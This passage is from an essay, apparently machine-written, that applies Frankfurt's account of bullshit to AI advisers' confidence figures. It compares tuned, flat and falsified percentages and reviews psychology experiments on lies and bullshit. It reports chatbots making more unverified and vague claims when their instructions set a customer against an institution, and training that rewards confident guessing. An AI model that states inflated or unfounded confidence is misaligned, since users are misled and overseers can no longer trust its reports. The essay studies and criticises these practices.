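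Other parts of the study count four verbal forms of bullshit: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers ("weasel words"), unverified claims and paltering. Another language model did most of the labelling. To check its labels, the researchers had 1,200 people judge a sample of 30 replies, with ten people judging each reply for each form. The people hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement ranged from 0.03 for weasel words to 0.18 for empty rhetoric and unverified claims, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. The model's labels matched the majority view in 70 to 90% of cases, and in every case where at least 80% of the people agreed. Clear examples are therefore easy to spot, but the finer counts depend heavily on what the labelling model classifies as bullshit.

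One of those counts is still relevant to companies that want their advice followed. When the researchers told an assistant to serve both the customer and an institution with its own interests, all four forms of bullshit became more common. Unverified claims rose by about 26 percentage points in GPT-4o-mini and 27 in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic. The conflict of interest in the instructions was enough to produce these increases without any retraining.

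### The index applied to displayed numbers

The researchers define their index for yes/no claims, but one can extend it to percentages by replacing the claim with the displayed number and calculating the ordinary correlation. Over the five worked estimates from 50% to 90%, the tuned display's numbers correlate with the estimates at about 0.996, so its index is about 0.004, compared with exactly 0 for a plain report. By this measure the tuned display is almost perfectly honest, although it overstates the adviser's confidence by about 15 points on average.

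A correlation doesn't change when every number is raised by the same amount or multiplied by the same factor. A company that adds ten points to every estimate therefore has an index of 0, and so does one that halves them all. The index measures concern for truth by whether the stated numbers move with the estimates, as a fast station clock moves with the time. It doesn't detect whether anyone tried to make the numbers right.

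A flat display has no defined correlation with the estimates, because it never changes. One could declare its index to be 1. But suppose designers set the formula's α to 0.01 and leave β at 2.94. The display then rises from 95.0% for an estimate of 50% to 95.1% for an estimate of 90%. Rounded to whole numbers, it shows 95% every time, and users could learn nothing from it. Before rounding, its correlation with the estimates is about 0.99 and its index about 0.01. Lowering α from 0.01 to 0 would make the display flat and move its index from nearly the best possible score to the worst.

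The result also depends on how people read the number. If users notice only whether the figure is at least 80%, it becomes a yes/no claim and the original formula applies. The plain report shows at least 80% for two of the five estimates and has an index of 0.13. The tuned display does so for four of them and has an index of 0.29. So the tuned display looks harmless when users read exact percentages, but considerably worse when they take away a rough impression.

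Reporting the average gap between the displayed number and the estimate would capture exaggeration. That gap is about 15 points for the tuned display, 25 for the flat 95% and 0 for the plain report. But a single deliberate false report among a thousand honest numbers would barely change the index or the average gap, though it might seriously harm one user. The overcautious blood-cell network gets a perfect score when its probabilities are displayed unchanged, because the index compares the display with the network's estimate, not with the actual cells. The index also doesn't capture a company's reasons for showing plain estimates.

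### Confidence that a language model states for itself

When a chatbot writes "I'm 90% sure", the model predicted the percentage as text, like the words around it. No designer fitted a formula to produce it, so we can't find the reason for the figure by examining a formula. We have to measure whether the figure follows any internal estimate. The extended index could help, as long as we also report the average gap.

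*Machine Bullshit* examined yes/no claims, not stated percentages. Its results suggest that training can weaken the link between a model's claims and its internal probabilities. DeVilling's trivia model words every answer with the same certainty, so it has no such link.

The scoring that developers use is a plausible cause. In a 2025 passage that Wyatt quotes, OpenAI's researchers explain that language models hallucinate because standard training and evaluation "reward guessing over acknowledging uncertainty". Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by saying "I don't know", so training it to score highly teaches it to guess. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, guessing averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, and the model does better by saying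 "I don't know".

With that penalty, guessing raises the model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above 50%. A refusal to answer therefore becomes informative, but the model still has no reason to tell the user whether its confidence is 60% or 95%. To give it one, developers would have to score the stated percentage itself with a proper scoring rule.

If developers reward satisfaction instead, a chatbot's stated confidence becomes a number chosen for its effect, although nobody decided on 90% for this painting. Satisfaction is also a worse target than the right answers that Vodrahalli and colleagues rewarded, because a user usually rates advice before she finds out whether it was good.

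## Is indifference to accuracy worse than a deliberate false report?

Frankfurt argues that someone who never thinks about whether a figure is accurate behaves worse than someone who knows the chance is 70% and reports 86%, although the deliberate false report seems worse. His reason is more about how lying and bullshitting affect the people who practise them over time than about any single statement.

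### The liar still needs the truth

A liar has to keep track of the truth because he shapes his falsehood around it. An art dealer who is 70% confident that a canvas is authentic but tells a buyer 86% must remember the 70% and make sure the price and the catalogue don't reveal it. Frankfurt describes a lie as an act with a sharp focus, which inserts one falsehood at one point in someone's beliefs.

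Frankfurt treats bullshitting as a continuing practice, citing a father in an Eric Ambler novel who advises his son never to tell a lie when he can bullshit his way through. Someone who follows this advice will make up the context as well as the claim, so the facts hardly restrict him. Frankfurt thinks that doing this for long enough may weaken or destroy a person's "normal habit of attending to the ways things are", which a liar exercises every time he lies. Frankfurt therefore concludes that "bullshit is a greater enemy of the truth than lies are".

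The argument compares habits. It gives no reason to think that one indifferent statement does more harm than one lie, and it barely addresses how badly either speaker treats the listener. Cova complains that accounts like this reduce bullshit to a symptom of a greater evil, indifference to truth. Comparing habits still suits confidence numbers, because designers who install a formula decide how the system will report every future estimate.

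### Ed, Winnie and Edwina

Reitsma (2025), in *Bullshitting as Deceptive Insinuation*, thinks Frankfurt's argument fails for most of the bullshit people encounter. He sets aside the idea that indifference to truth is the essence of bullshit, and keeps a different contrast he finds in Frankfurt's essay, between stating a falsehood outright and insinuating one. A man with empty pockets who says he has $20 is lying. If he says it in an ingratiating tone so that his listener will think him sincere, he is also insinuating something false about himself, which Reitsma calls bullshitting.

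On this view, the 86% is again both a lie and bullshit, because the designers display a chance that they think is wrong and imply that it is their best estimate.

Reitsma's main example is a television commercial for a weight-loss pill that nobody has shown to be safe or effective. The commercial implies that scientists have approved the pill but never says so. Three people at an advertising agency made it. Ed and Winnie know that the implication is false. When someone asks Ed whether the commercial is accurate, he replies that the pill has met the most rigorous scientific standards, which adds a lie to the bullshit. Nobody asks Winnie, so she never has to lie. Edwina has never wondered whether the pill works. She used market research and psychological testing to choose every word and image to sell it.

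Only Edwina fits Frankfurt's description. If indifference were essential to bullshit, Ed and Winnie would not be bullshitting. Reitsma finds that hard to accept, since all three made the same commercial for the same purpose. He thinks Frankfurt's essay supports conflicting answers. Frankfurt writes that producing bullshit requires no conviction about the truth, so a bullshitter could still have one, but he also writes that indifference is the essence of bullshit, which would rule that out.

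Even Edwina's indifference is what Reitsma calls local. She ignores the facts about one pill, but she may care a lot about baseball or be an expert on German Romantic poetry. Frankfurt's argument is about people with global indifference, who have stopped paying attention to how things are in general. Reitsma nicknames this argument "makes stupider" and remarks that it is mainly a warning about the harm bullshitters do to themselves, which is odd support for a moral charge.

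Reitsma raises two objections to the argument. It doesn't apply to Ed and Winnie, who noticed the truth about the pill without much effort. It doesn't fit Edwina well either, because she can sell the pill only if she knows what her audience will find plausible, so she has to pay close attention to some facts. A person who was indifferent to everything could not deceive anyone, since she would have no idea what she wanted them to believe. Reitsma allows that a few people and some parts of the internet come close to Frankfurt's description, but he thinks ordinary insinuation is far more common.

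The objections refute the prediction that bullshitters lose track of the truth in general, but a narrower worry remains. People who take the pill need someone to know whether it is safe, and Edwina's excellent knowledge of television audiences does not help them. Makers of a confidence display can likewise know a great deal about how people respond to numbers and very little about how often their adviser is right. Their indifference would be limited to the adviser's accuracy, but that is exactly what the user wants to know.

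Reitsma also doubts that we can usually tell whether the lies or the bullshit did more damage. Ed, Winnie and Edwina all helped to dupe the same customers. Real deceivers mix the two, and someone like Edwina rarely stays ignorant for long, because eventually somebody asks whether she has checked. Companies mix them too. A statistician may know that 86% stands for 70%, while a product manager has only heard that users do better with the new display, and a salesman assures a hospital that the figures are accurate. The user loses the same amount whoever was lying. It is more useful to ask what each kind of display leaves intact.

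### Does anyone still know the estimate?

In *Varieties of Insincerity*, McKinnon (2006) describes liars as committed truth-seekers but poor truth-sharers. This description fits the designers of the tuned display. They needed a good estimate before they could work out how far to exaggerate it, so they have a reason to keep the 70% estimate accurate even though they don't show it.

Suppose a company trains a network to produce whatever percentage makes users accept its advice, with no separate estimate of how likely the advice is to be right. If users accept anything marked 85% or more, every figure from 85% upwards earns the same reward, so the training does nothing to separate an answer with a 60% chance of being right from one with a 95% chance. If a hospital then asked for the real chance, the company would have no estimate to look up and would have to test the system from the beginning.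 Frankfurt's fear that indifference to the truth makes people worse at finding it seems right about this kind of system, although no person has become worse at finding the truth.

If the company rewards right decisions instead of acceptance, the training has to take account of which answers are right, at least where that affects users. A system may also keep an internal estimate that it no longer reports, as the language models in *Machine Bullshit* seem to have done with their internal probabilities, but someone then has to extract and check it.

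An organisation can lose track of accuracy when it judges work by another measure. In *Frankfurtian Bullshit 2.0*, Robison-Greene (2025) borrows the idea of value capture from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. For example, a person buys a fitness tracker to stay healthy and ends up exercising to keep a streak going. Robison-Greene applies this to social media, where people who once wanted to say true things come to want likes and shares. The same could happen to a team that builds an AI adviser if managers judge it by how often users accept the advice. The calibration tests would stop because no one's work depended on them, without anyone deciding that accuracy was unimportant. This seems more likely than the route Frankfurt describes, in which individuals lose a mental habit.

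Robison-Greene also argues more broadly that AI systems are "virtual wantons". Frankfurt used "wanton" for a being that acts on its desires without caring which desires move it, as he thought animals and small children do. In her view, AI systems care neither about truth nor about people, which makes their bullshit uniquely dangerous. A chatbot lacks the concern for the patient that guides a human therapist's advice. But this argument applies to everything an AI system produces, so a calibrated 70% would be bullshit along with the 86%. The argument therefore can't be used to rank the displays, and any difference between them has to come from the people who choose what the system is for.

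Where the estimate does survive, someone who knows the tuning formula can recover it from the screen. One undoes the formula by subtracting β and dividing by α:

log-odds of the estimate = (log-odds of the displayed number − β) / α

With α = β = 1, a displayed 86% has log-odds of 1.82. Subtracting 1 leaves 0.82, which is 69%. The original estimate was 70%, and the one-point difference comes from rounding the displayed number from 86.4% to 86%. The same calculation converts displayed values of 80%, 92% and 96% to 60%, 81% and 90%, when the estimates were 60%, 80% and 90%.

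A flat display has an α of zero, so no one can recover the underlying probability by dividing by α. Even someone who knows exactly how the company produced the 95% can't tell a painting with a 60% chance from one with a 90% chance. Occasional deliberate false reports are no better in this respect. If a company shows 55% in place of 90% on one answer in a hundred and keeps no list of those answers, an outsider can't tell which figures to correct.

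The tuned display does less permanent damage. Suppose a clinic discovers after two years that its staff have relied too heavily on the numbers. If the display was tuned, the clinic can convert all the old records back in an afternoon and see which cases to review. It can't do this with a flat display, because thousands of records are all marked 95% and there is no way to sort them.

This is a real advantage, but only for someone who has the formula. The user doesn't have it, and if the company published it, the number would probably lose much of its effect. She is like a customer whose bank has recorded her balance correctly but sends her a different figure.

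### Numbers used for other decisions

A number tuned for one decision can do harm in another, as the $800 painting showed, and it can also stop a person from looking for better evidence. Suppose the user wins $100 if she names a painting's period correctly, and she can pay $20 for a specialist who is never wrong. If the adviser has a 70% chance of being right, following it is worth $70 on average and hiring the specialist is worth $80, so she should hire the specialist. If she believes the displayed 86%, following the adviser seems to be worth $86, so she doesn't hire the specialist and ends up $10 worse off on average.

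A deliberate lie of 86% would cost her the same $10. But a liar usually has one listener and one decision in mind, and may know that this listener has no specialist to call. Designers who tune a formula on one task show its numbers to everyone who uses the system, for any purpose. This kind of damage therefore comes more from how widely the numbers are shown than from indifference itself, though designers who cared about the figure's accuracy would avoid causing it.

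Economists and computer scientists have studied how accurate a number has to be for a given decision. In Bayesian persuasion, a standard model, a sender who knows something about the world chooses what to signal to a receiver to influence what the receiver does. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (Tang, Fang and Zhang, 2025) adapts this model to a sender who learns to predict an outcome from past data and publishes the predictions to influence many people. It requires the predictions to be unbiased given the receiver's best response, meaning that they must be right on average across the cases in which a person responds in a given way.

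An invented example shows how much this permits. An adviser assesses 200 paintings, of which 100 have a 90% chance of being Baroque and 100 have a 70% chance. The display reverses their order, showing 78% for the 90% group and 82% for the 70% group. Ana can buy any painting for $750 and resell it for $1,000 if it is Baroque and nothing if it isn't, so she buys whenever the number is above 75%. She therefore buys all 200. The numbers she saw average 80%, and 160 of the 200 paintings (80%) are Baroque, so the numbers are unbiased for her decision.

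Ben has to pay $800, so he buys only paintings marked above 80%. He buys the hundred marked 82%, of which 70 are Baroque, and loses $10,000. He passes over the other hundred, on which he would have made $10,000. The display that met the requirement for Ana leads Ben to buy the wrong paintings. Nobody would choose those numbers deliberately, but a designer who checks only one kind of decision could make a milder version of this mistake without noticing.

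The tuned display from the illustration does not meet the requirement even for Ana. It shows 96% and 86% for the two groups, which average 91%, but 80% of the paintings she buys are Baroque.

*Persuasive Calibration* (2025) studies a similar problem, in which a designer chooses predictions for a recipient who trusts them. Someone outside limits the expected calibration error, and the designer chooses the predictions that benefit her most within that limit. The tuned display's error over those 200 paintings is 11 points, so a limit of five points would rule it out. The limit restricts the designer's error even if she cares nothing about accuracy, which suggests that Frankfurt's question about motive matters less where somebody checks the numbers.

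### Which is harder to catch?

Reitsma argues that Ambler's character was right to prefer bullshit, for four reasons he finds in Frankfurt. A liar has to assert what he thinks is false, whereas an insinuator can choose among many statements that give the same impression. Insinuation therefore leaves more room for creativity. It is also harder to catch, because the accused can truthfully reply that she never said it, and the accuser must then prove what she meant. Finally, people tend to be less indignant about it. Reitsma finds this last reason the weakest, because he would mind a white lie about his clothes less than a sustained attempt to sell him an untested pill. Experiments would be needed to show whether people do react more mildly to bullshit.

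Reitsma agrees that bullshit can be worse than lying in one respect, because bullshitters are harder to catch. Deterring a wrong takes stiffer penalties when it is harder to detect. Liars and bullshitters both force everyone else to be on guard, but exposing bullshitters takes more time and effort.

Confidence numbers complicate the point, because a user can expose an inaccurate one only by keeping a record of outcomes. Suppose she records 20 answers marked 86%. About 17 should be right if the number is accurate, but with the tuned display about 14 will be. An accurate display would do that badly only about one time in twenty, so she has good reason to be suspicious. If an adviser is right 90% of the time but always shows 95%, she needs about 75 answers to detect the error, although she will notice much sooner that the figure never changes.

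A single deliberate false report is harder to expose than either of these. If a company shows 55% for one painting to put a buyer off, and the painting turns out to be Baroque, nothing looks wrong, because paintings given an honest 55% would be Baroque more than half the time. The lie won't show up in records of outcomes unless the company repeats it often. Inspectors visiting the company would also find the tuned display first, because its α and β are written into the software, while the one-off lie may exist only in an email or somebody's memory.

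So the rare lie is better hidden than the bullshit, although Reitsma expects the opposite in conversation. His argument applies best to a display with a vague label. A company that shows "Confidence: 86%" can reply that it never said the number was the chance of being right, and the user then has to argue about what the label implied.

### What the user is owed

Arguments about habits and detection leave out how each practice treats the person who reads the number. Johnson, whose definition of bullshit excludes outright lies, addresses this for advertisers in *Bullshit Advertising*. He says people bullshit when, without a good excuse, they put a competing interest ahead of any impartial interest in whether what they assert or imply is true. His example of plain indifference is a recording that tells callers "your call is important to us."

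Johnson argues that bullshitting is wrong under the two best-known ethical theories, but less bad than lying under both. A utilitarian judges actions by their expected consequences for everyone. Lies usually serve only the liar, and they weaken people's trust in one another's words, which John Stuart Mill considered the main support of social life. Bullshit also weakens that trust, but a bullshitter's claims are less likely to be false than a liar's, so Johnson expects them to do less harm.

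That reason does not apply to a tuned number. The Fourth of July orator may happen to say something true, because she ignores the facts, and a flat 95% is occasionally accurate by luck. But the formula with α = β = 1 raises every estimate short of complete certainty, so the numbers it displays for those estimates are always too high. Johnson's comparison depends only on the chance of being false, and in that respect the tuned display is in the same position as a lie.

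The other theory comes from Kant, who held that people must never treat others merely as means. People can exercise their reason only on true information, so a liar who deliberately supplies false information attacks the listener's ability to decide for herself. Johnson thinks the bullshitter is less vicious because he doesn't set out to give her falsehoods, though he values something else, such as a sale, above giving her what she needs to reason.

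Designers of a tuned display could claim the milder verdict if they exaggerate only to help people absorb the 70%. That defence would be fair if they had tested the display for that result. But they measured people's final answers, and they would have kept the 86% even if it had worked by making users believe it. It is true that they don't aim to make users believe a false number, but only because they don't care whether users believe it.

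However, Johnson also argues that people and legal systems can defend themselves better against lies than against bullshit, because lies and their effects are easier to recognise. He thinks the individual lie is worse but the spread of bullshit is more insidious. Both judgements seem right for confidence numbers, except that with these numbers the rare deliberate false report escapes detection.

### When the number is meant to help

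Frankfurt's typical bullshitters serve themselves, but designers who tune a confidence display may do so to help the user, which seems to make their conduct much easier to defend.

Good intentions don't settle whether something is a lie, though. Frankfurt recalls that St Augustine sorted lies into eight kinds, seven of which people tell only because they think they need them for some further end. Augustine thought people tell these seven kinds unwillingly, and he called only someone who enjoys lying a real liar. A liar can therefore mean well, as can a bullshitter. Johnson accepts that there are benevolent lies, such as those parents tell their children, and perhaps benevolent bullshit, but he doesn't treat benevolence alone as a sufficient excuse. The excuses he gives are more drastic. For example, a man isn't bullshitting if kidnappers force him at gunpoint to declare that some verse he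 has never read is true.

Some bullshit is acceptable. Maes and Schaubroeck point out that people often talk to comfort one another or keep a conversation going, and accuracy then doesn't matter. They cite the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who says that polite phrases like "How nice to see you" are not dishonest because everyone knows the convention. Reitsma makes the same point about poker, where players agree to be bluffed when they sit down at the table. But he adds that Frankfurt must be mainly concerned with settings that are supposed to provide the truth. Advice given with a percentage is clearly such a setting, and the user has not agreed to be bluffed.

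Designers could defend the modified number as a nudge, which usually means a change in how options are presented that makes people likely to choose well while leaving them free to do otherwise. A canteen nudges its customers when it puts fruit at eye level. Designers could argue that any display influences people, so they might as well choose the figure that leads to better answers. If people often fail to use calibrated confidence correctly, as Vodrahalli and colleagues suppose, a plain 70% may lead to worse answers than a modified figure.

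Unlike the canteen's customers, who can still see the cake, the user of the tuned display can't see the 70%, so she can't reject the nudge and use the original figure to decide. She loses an accurate number but gets better answers on average. That might be worth it, but someone else made the choice for her without telling her.

A lower average loss can also hide users who are made worse off. The invented user from before, who leans towards Renaissance and discounts what she reads, has an average loss of 0.74 if she sees 70% and 0.69 if she sees 86%. Another user, who has no opinion of his own and takes the number at face value, has an average loss of 0.61 if he sees 70% and 0.70 if he sees 86%. If four users in five are like her, showing 86% lowers the average loss across all users by about 0.02, so the fitting selects 86%. The remaining fifth are worse off whenever they use the system because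 they read the number as they were supposed to, and they would have good reason to refuse this trade if it were offered to them.

The philosopher Scott Kimbrough has a harsher defence of bullshit. He thinks people respect advertisers' ends and have little sympathy for those who fall for the advertisements, who are suckers and deserve what they get. Johnson replies that liars also have jobs to do, and that calling the victim a sucker doesn't excuse the person who duped him. Confidence numbers show another weakness in Kimbrough's view. The user who takes 86% at face value has not been lazy or greedy. The 70% is hidden from him, and he could have avoided the mistake only by distrusting the adviser or keeping his own records.

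### A kind lie and a kind formula

A lie and a tuned number can overstate a risk by the same amount, and both can be meant to save lives. A forecaster calculates a 70% chance that the river will flood a village, but tells her stubborn neighbour 86% because she wants him to leave. In another country, the weather service has found that more people leave in time when its app shows 86%, so the app shows 86% whenever the calculated chance is 70%.

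Indifference to accuracy and a deliberate false report are equally bad for a person who packs his car and drives away. If the village stays dry, he has lost the same night's sleep either way. The neighbour may feel more betrayed, since somebody he knows told him something to his face that she believed was false. The weather service has better evidence than the forecaster, who is only guessing that 86% will make him leave and that 70% won't.

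Their effects over time differ. Of every hundred warnings marked 86%, an accurate service would be wrong about 14 times, and this one is wrong 30 times. Residents who remember the false alarms will start to discount the warnings, including the correct ones. Mill feared this harm from convenient untruths. The forecaster's lie risks only one man's trust in her, unless she lies habitually.

She is also reluctant to lie. Frankfurt observes that most people treat a statement's falsity as a reason, however weak, not to make it. If the forecaster thought 80% would be enough to move her neighbour, she would say 80%, and if she thought the true figure of 70% would be enough, she would say that. The formula has no penalty for inaccuracy, so if 95% got slightly more people to leave without causing more wrong decisions, the fitting would produce 95%. A kind liar who dislikes lying will usually tell the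 smallest lie that works, but an equally kind designer who gives accuracy no weight has no reason to limit the exaggeration.

When both exaggerate by 16 points, the well-meant lie seems no worse than the well-meant formula for the person who hears it, but the formula is worse as a policy. The weather service could change that by penalizing every point of exaggeration when it fits the formula and keeping a record of the 70%. It would then resemble the reluctant forecaster, with better evidence about what moves people, and it would still owe residents the real figure if they asked for it.

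## How do people respond to lies and to bullshit in experiments?

Frankfurt thought that people tolerate bullshit more readily than lies, though he did not explain why, and that bullshit is the greater enemy of the truth. Psychologists have combined these claims into the insidious bullshit hypothesis, which holds that people judge bullshitting less harshly than lying and that bullshitting does more harm. Either half could be true without the other. In a master's thesis, *Considering the Source of Deception*, Curran (2024) words the second half more cautiously, writing that the consequences of bullshit can be "just as bad, if not worse". That version is hard to refute, because an experiment that found no difference in harm would also support it.

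If the hypothesis holds for confidence numbers, users will more easily forgive a company that tuned its numbers than one that falsified them, and they will believe the tuned numbers for longer.

### Who gets the harsher verdict

Most of the experiments that support the hypothesis come from John Petrocelli, a psychologist at Wake Forest University, and his collaborators. In 2021 his group published two experiments, each testing one half of it. In the first, participants rated people who lied or bullshitted and judged their motives. The researchers had chosen which motives to ask about by asking 25 students whether bullshitting is as bad as lying, and why. Participants judged the bullshitters less harshly. How ignorant the speaker seemed, how dishonest he seemed, and whether he seemed to be expressing an opinion helped to explain the difference statistically.

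Neither ignorance nor opinion is a good excuse for a tuned display. Its designers know that the estimate is 70%, and a percentage from a computer doesn't look like somebody's opinion. If people are lenient towards bullshitters because they take them for ignorant or opinionated, they may be much less lenient towards these designers.

*Evaluating the social perceptions of bullshit versus lying* (Mtengwana, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of South Africa, found the milder verdict on bullshit in a first study of 216 people but not in a second study of 190. The second result is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it may seem, because a study of that size would miss a true difference of 0.3 standard deviations nearly half the time, even if participants were split evenly between lying and bullshitting. The first study was hardly bigger, so the two together leave the question open.

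Intentions also seem to matter. Cole, McIlwee and colleagues (2020) report three studies in *That's BS! the Effects of Intentions and Consequences on Perceptions of Bullshitters*, a conference poster from DePaul University. Participants read short stories and rated the characters' warmth, competence and morality. Two studies compared bullshitters with liars, and the other compared malicious bullshitters with benign ones. Participants rated liars and malicious bullshitters worst, while the consequences of what the characters said had mixed effects.

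This suggests that people are not lenient about bullshit as such, and that a company caught inflating its numbers to sell paintings could not expect much tolerance. However, as the poster describes the studies, only the bullshitters' intent varied, so the results don't show how people would compare a kind liar, such as the forecaster who exaggerates the flood risk to save her neighbour, with a malicious bullshitter.

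Zubia Landa suggested that tolerance of bullshit may depend partly on the speaker's social position. Little evidence supports this so far, though nobody has tested her exact claim. In a third study, with 180 people, Mtengwana varied the speaker's status and whether he belonged to the participants' own group. Neither changed how receptive people were to pseudo-profound bullshit, meaning impressive-sounding sentences with no clear content. Curran asked 238 people in one study and 512 in another about the accuracy, harm and social consequences of lies and bullshit on social media. His results supported the hypothesis, but whether the source belonged to the participants' group made no significant difference. Petrocelli supervised Curran's thesis, so it isn't independent confirmation.

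### The gluten-free pizza

In the second of the 2021 experiments, bullshit had more effect than lies on what participants believed to be true and on their attitudes to things they had never come across before. A 2023 study tested whether such an influence lasts. According to *New psychology research reveals the insidious nature of bullshit* (Dolan, 2026), an article on the news site PsyPost, participants read an advertisement for an invented gluten-free pizza and then learned that the advertiser was either a known liar or a known bullshitter. Two weeks later, those who had heard about a bullshitter liked the pizza more than those who had heard about a liar.

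Petrocelli and his colleagues were looking for what psychologists call a sleeper effect. Someone reads a persuasive message, learns that its source is unreliable and discounts the message. Over the following weeks she remembers the message better than the warning, so the message gains influence. The researchers think people dismiss a known lie outright but dismiss bullshit less completely, so bullshit can regain more influence later.

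A difference after two weeks does not alone show that anything grew. *Bullshit Can be More Persuasive Than Lies* (Petrocelli, Seta and Seta, 2022), a conference poster on a similar test, reports that people warned about bullshit had attitudes closer to the advertiser's message immediately as well as later. If the same was true of the pizza, part of the gap was there from the start. A sleeper effect requires a rise between the first measurement and the second. Dolan does report that the bullshitter's influence grew, but he doesn't say by how much, and a small rise in how much people like an imaginary pizza would be weak evidence for predictions about medical software.

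### Repeated statements

*When fools have greater influence than liars*, a 2026 paper by Petrocelli, Elijah Rice and Joseph Curran in *Current Psychology*, reports three more experiments. According to Dolan, 204 students in the first experiment rated how likely 42 statements were to be true, on an 11-point scale. Half of the statements were true. The researchers told the students that the statements came from an average person, a known liar or a known bullshitter, and defined the last two. Students believed the average person most, the bullshitter less and the liar least.

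We should expect that order from sensible readers. Suppose a student knows nothing about the subject of a statement. If she thinks an average person gets such things right 80% of the time, she should give the statement an 80% chance of being true. If she thinks a known liar says something true only 30% of the time, she should give it 30%. A bullshitter who ignores the truth might be right as often as wrong, which gives 50%. So the first experiment shows that people learn more about a statement from the word "liar" than from the word "bullshitter". It doesn't show that anyone was fooled.

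The other two experiments are better evidence of harm, because they tested whether repetition makes people believe bullshit. People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* combines 182 studies with 31,184 participants and puts the effect at 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. A typical repeated statement therefore gets a higher rating than about 64% of new ones. The effect varied a good deal between studies, partly because of the instructions people got when they first saw the statements.

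In the second experiment, 293 students first rated how interesting they found 66 statements, some of which appeared twice. Later they rated the truth of 88 statements, some seen earlier and some new, on a six-point scale. One group learned that the author had instructions to include some obvious lies, another that the author had instructions to write without regard for the truth, and a control group was told neither. Half the warned students got the warning before they saw any statements, and the other half only before the final ratings.

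Early warnings reduced the illusory truth effect in every group. Late warnings led the liar and control groups to lower their ratings of the repeated falsehoods, but did not work for the bullshit group. Petrocelli told Dolan that the illusory truth effect in that case was the strongest in the experiment.

One explanation is that students thought bullshit was less likely to be false. The third experiment, with 318 students, was meant to rule this out by telling each group that exactly half the statements were false, lies or bullshit, depending on the group. It found the same pattern. But bullshit can be true. A student told that half the statements are lies will expect about half to be false, while a student who is told that half are bullshit, and who thinks bullshit is true half the time, will expect a quarter to be false. Unless the instructions prevented this difference, the student told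 about bullshit has less reason to distrust a statement she remembers from the first list, and her smaller correction may be reasonable.

Petrocelli regards the result as the clearest sign of insidiousness that he and his colleagues could have hoped for. He may well be right, since the pattern appeared twice. The result would be more convincing if an independent laboratory had found it, and if the researchers had used the same words to tell each group how many statements were false.

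### From trivia to percentages

These experiments are far from enough to predict how people will react to an exaggerated confidence number. Petrocelli notes that he tested only one form of harm, and that his participants read a description of a bullshitter rather than watching one. He also wants to test emotional subjects such as politics and health instead of neutral trivia, and sources that people haven't been warned about.

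The last of these is the usual situation with a confidence display. The user isn't warned that the 86% comes from a bullshitter, and she probably doesn't think of software as something that could be one. The experiments all involved human sources and measured whether people believed statements, liked a product or thought badly of a speaker. None measured how far people followed advice.

Their main finding may not carry over either. A student who hears that an author ignored the truth learns nothing about which way the author's statements are wrong. The tuned display with α = β = 1 always errs upwards. A user who learns only that designers tuned the 86% for its effect may not guess this and may keep her belief near 86%. If she learns that they falsified it, she will probably suspect that they raised it. She would then correct her belief more after hearing about a lie than about tuning, though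 the true figure is 70% in both cases.

Repetition also works differently on a screen, where the user sees each painting once and no statement about a painting is repeated. Only the suggestion that the adviser is nearly always right is repeated, most plainly in a flat display that puts 95% beside forty paintings in a row. People may come to accept that suggestion without considering it. However, Petrocelli's students first saw the statements while rating how interesting they were, whereas users of the painting adviser are trying to get the answer right. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* reports that the effect does not appear when people concentrate on accuracy.

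### An experiment with the same number

A better test would show everyone the same overstated numbers and vary only what they learn about them afterwards. Participants would judge 40 paintings with the help of the tuned display. They wouldn't find out which of their answers were right, because feedback would let them discover the exaggeration. The researchers would then randomly give each person one of three explanations.

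| Group | What participants learn about the 86% |
|---|---|
| Falsified | The designers believed that the figure was wrong and showed it so that people would believe it. |
| Tuned | The designers showed whichever figure led people to the best answers, and gave its accuracy no weight. |
| Faulty | A programming error raised the figures, and nobody noticed. |

The third group is needed because people might react to learning that a number is wrong, whatever the reason. Half of each group would also learn that answers marked 86% have been right 70% of the time. These people would all have the same information about the adviser's accuracy, and only the reason for the error would differ between groups. The other half, like Petrocelli's students, would have only the reason to help them judge how wrong the number is.

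Every explanation that mentions the designers would have to give them the same aim, such as helping people name the right period. Otherwise the experiment might measure the reaction to bad intentions that Cole and colleagues found. A further round could change the aim to selling paintings.

Participants would then judge 20 new paintings with the same display, and another 20 two weeks later, in case a sleeper effect appears. The researchers would need three main measures:

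- Trust is the simplest, since people can rate how honest and how competent they think the makers of the adviser are. The two ratings should be separate, because a programming error might damage only the second.
- Reliance is how far someone moves towards the advice, as a share of the distance she could have moved. A user who starts 40% sure of Baroque, sees 86% and ends at 63% has moved 23 of 46 points, or half the distance.
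- To measure the correction of beliefs, the researchers would ask how many of 100 answers marked 86% are right. Someone who says 84 before the explanation and 77 after it has closed half the gap to the true figure of 70. If she says 81 two weeks later, she has lost more than half of that correction.

The researchers should also count right answers, since users who rely less on a good adviser may get fewer right. They should also offer people a choice that depends on the exact figure, such as the earlier one between following the adviser and paying for a specialist.

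Six groups of about 175 people would give the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between any two groups. If one person in five did not return after two weeks, the researchers would have to recruit about 1,300 people, well over twice as many as the largest study above. Detecting smaller differences would require more people.

Petrocelli's worry that his participants saw only a label applies less here. Users of a confidence display never see its designers at work, so they could learn the reason for a number only from a description, perhaps in a newspaper or a company's apology. The researchers also might not have to invent anything. If the tuned number is both a lie and bullshit, the first two explanations can both be true of one display, and each group would hear only one of them until the end of the study.

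The insidious bullshit hypothesis predicts that the tuned group will think better of the designers than the falsified group, rely on the display more and correct their beliefs less, and that these differences will remain after two weeks. If the differences appeared only among people who never learned the 70% figure, they would come from what people inferred from the words "falsified" and "tuned", and publishing the record would be enough to remove them. If they appeared even among people who knew the figure, those people would be relying on a number they had reason to reject, and doing so because its makers meant no particular lie. That would give Frankfurt's fear much stronger support.

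The falsified group could also end up worse off. People who learn that the adviser lied to them may stop listening to it, even when it is right, while the tuned group may keep following it with too much confidence and still get more of the paintings right.
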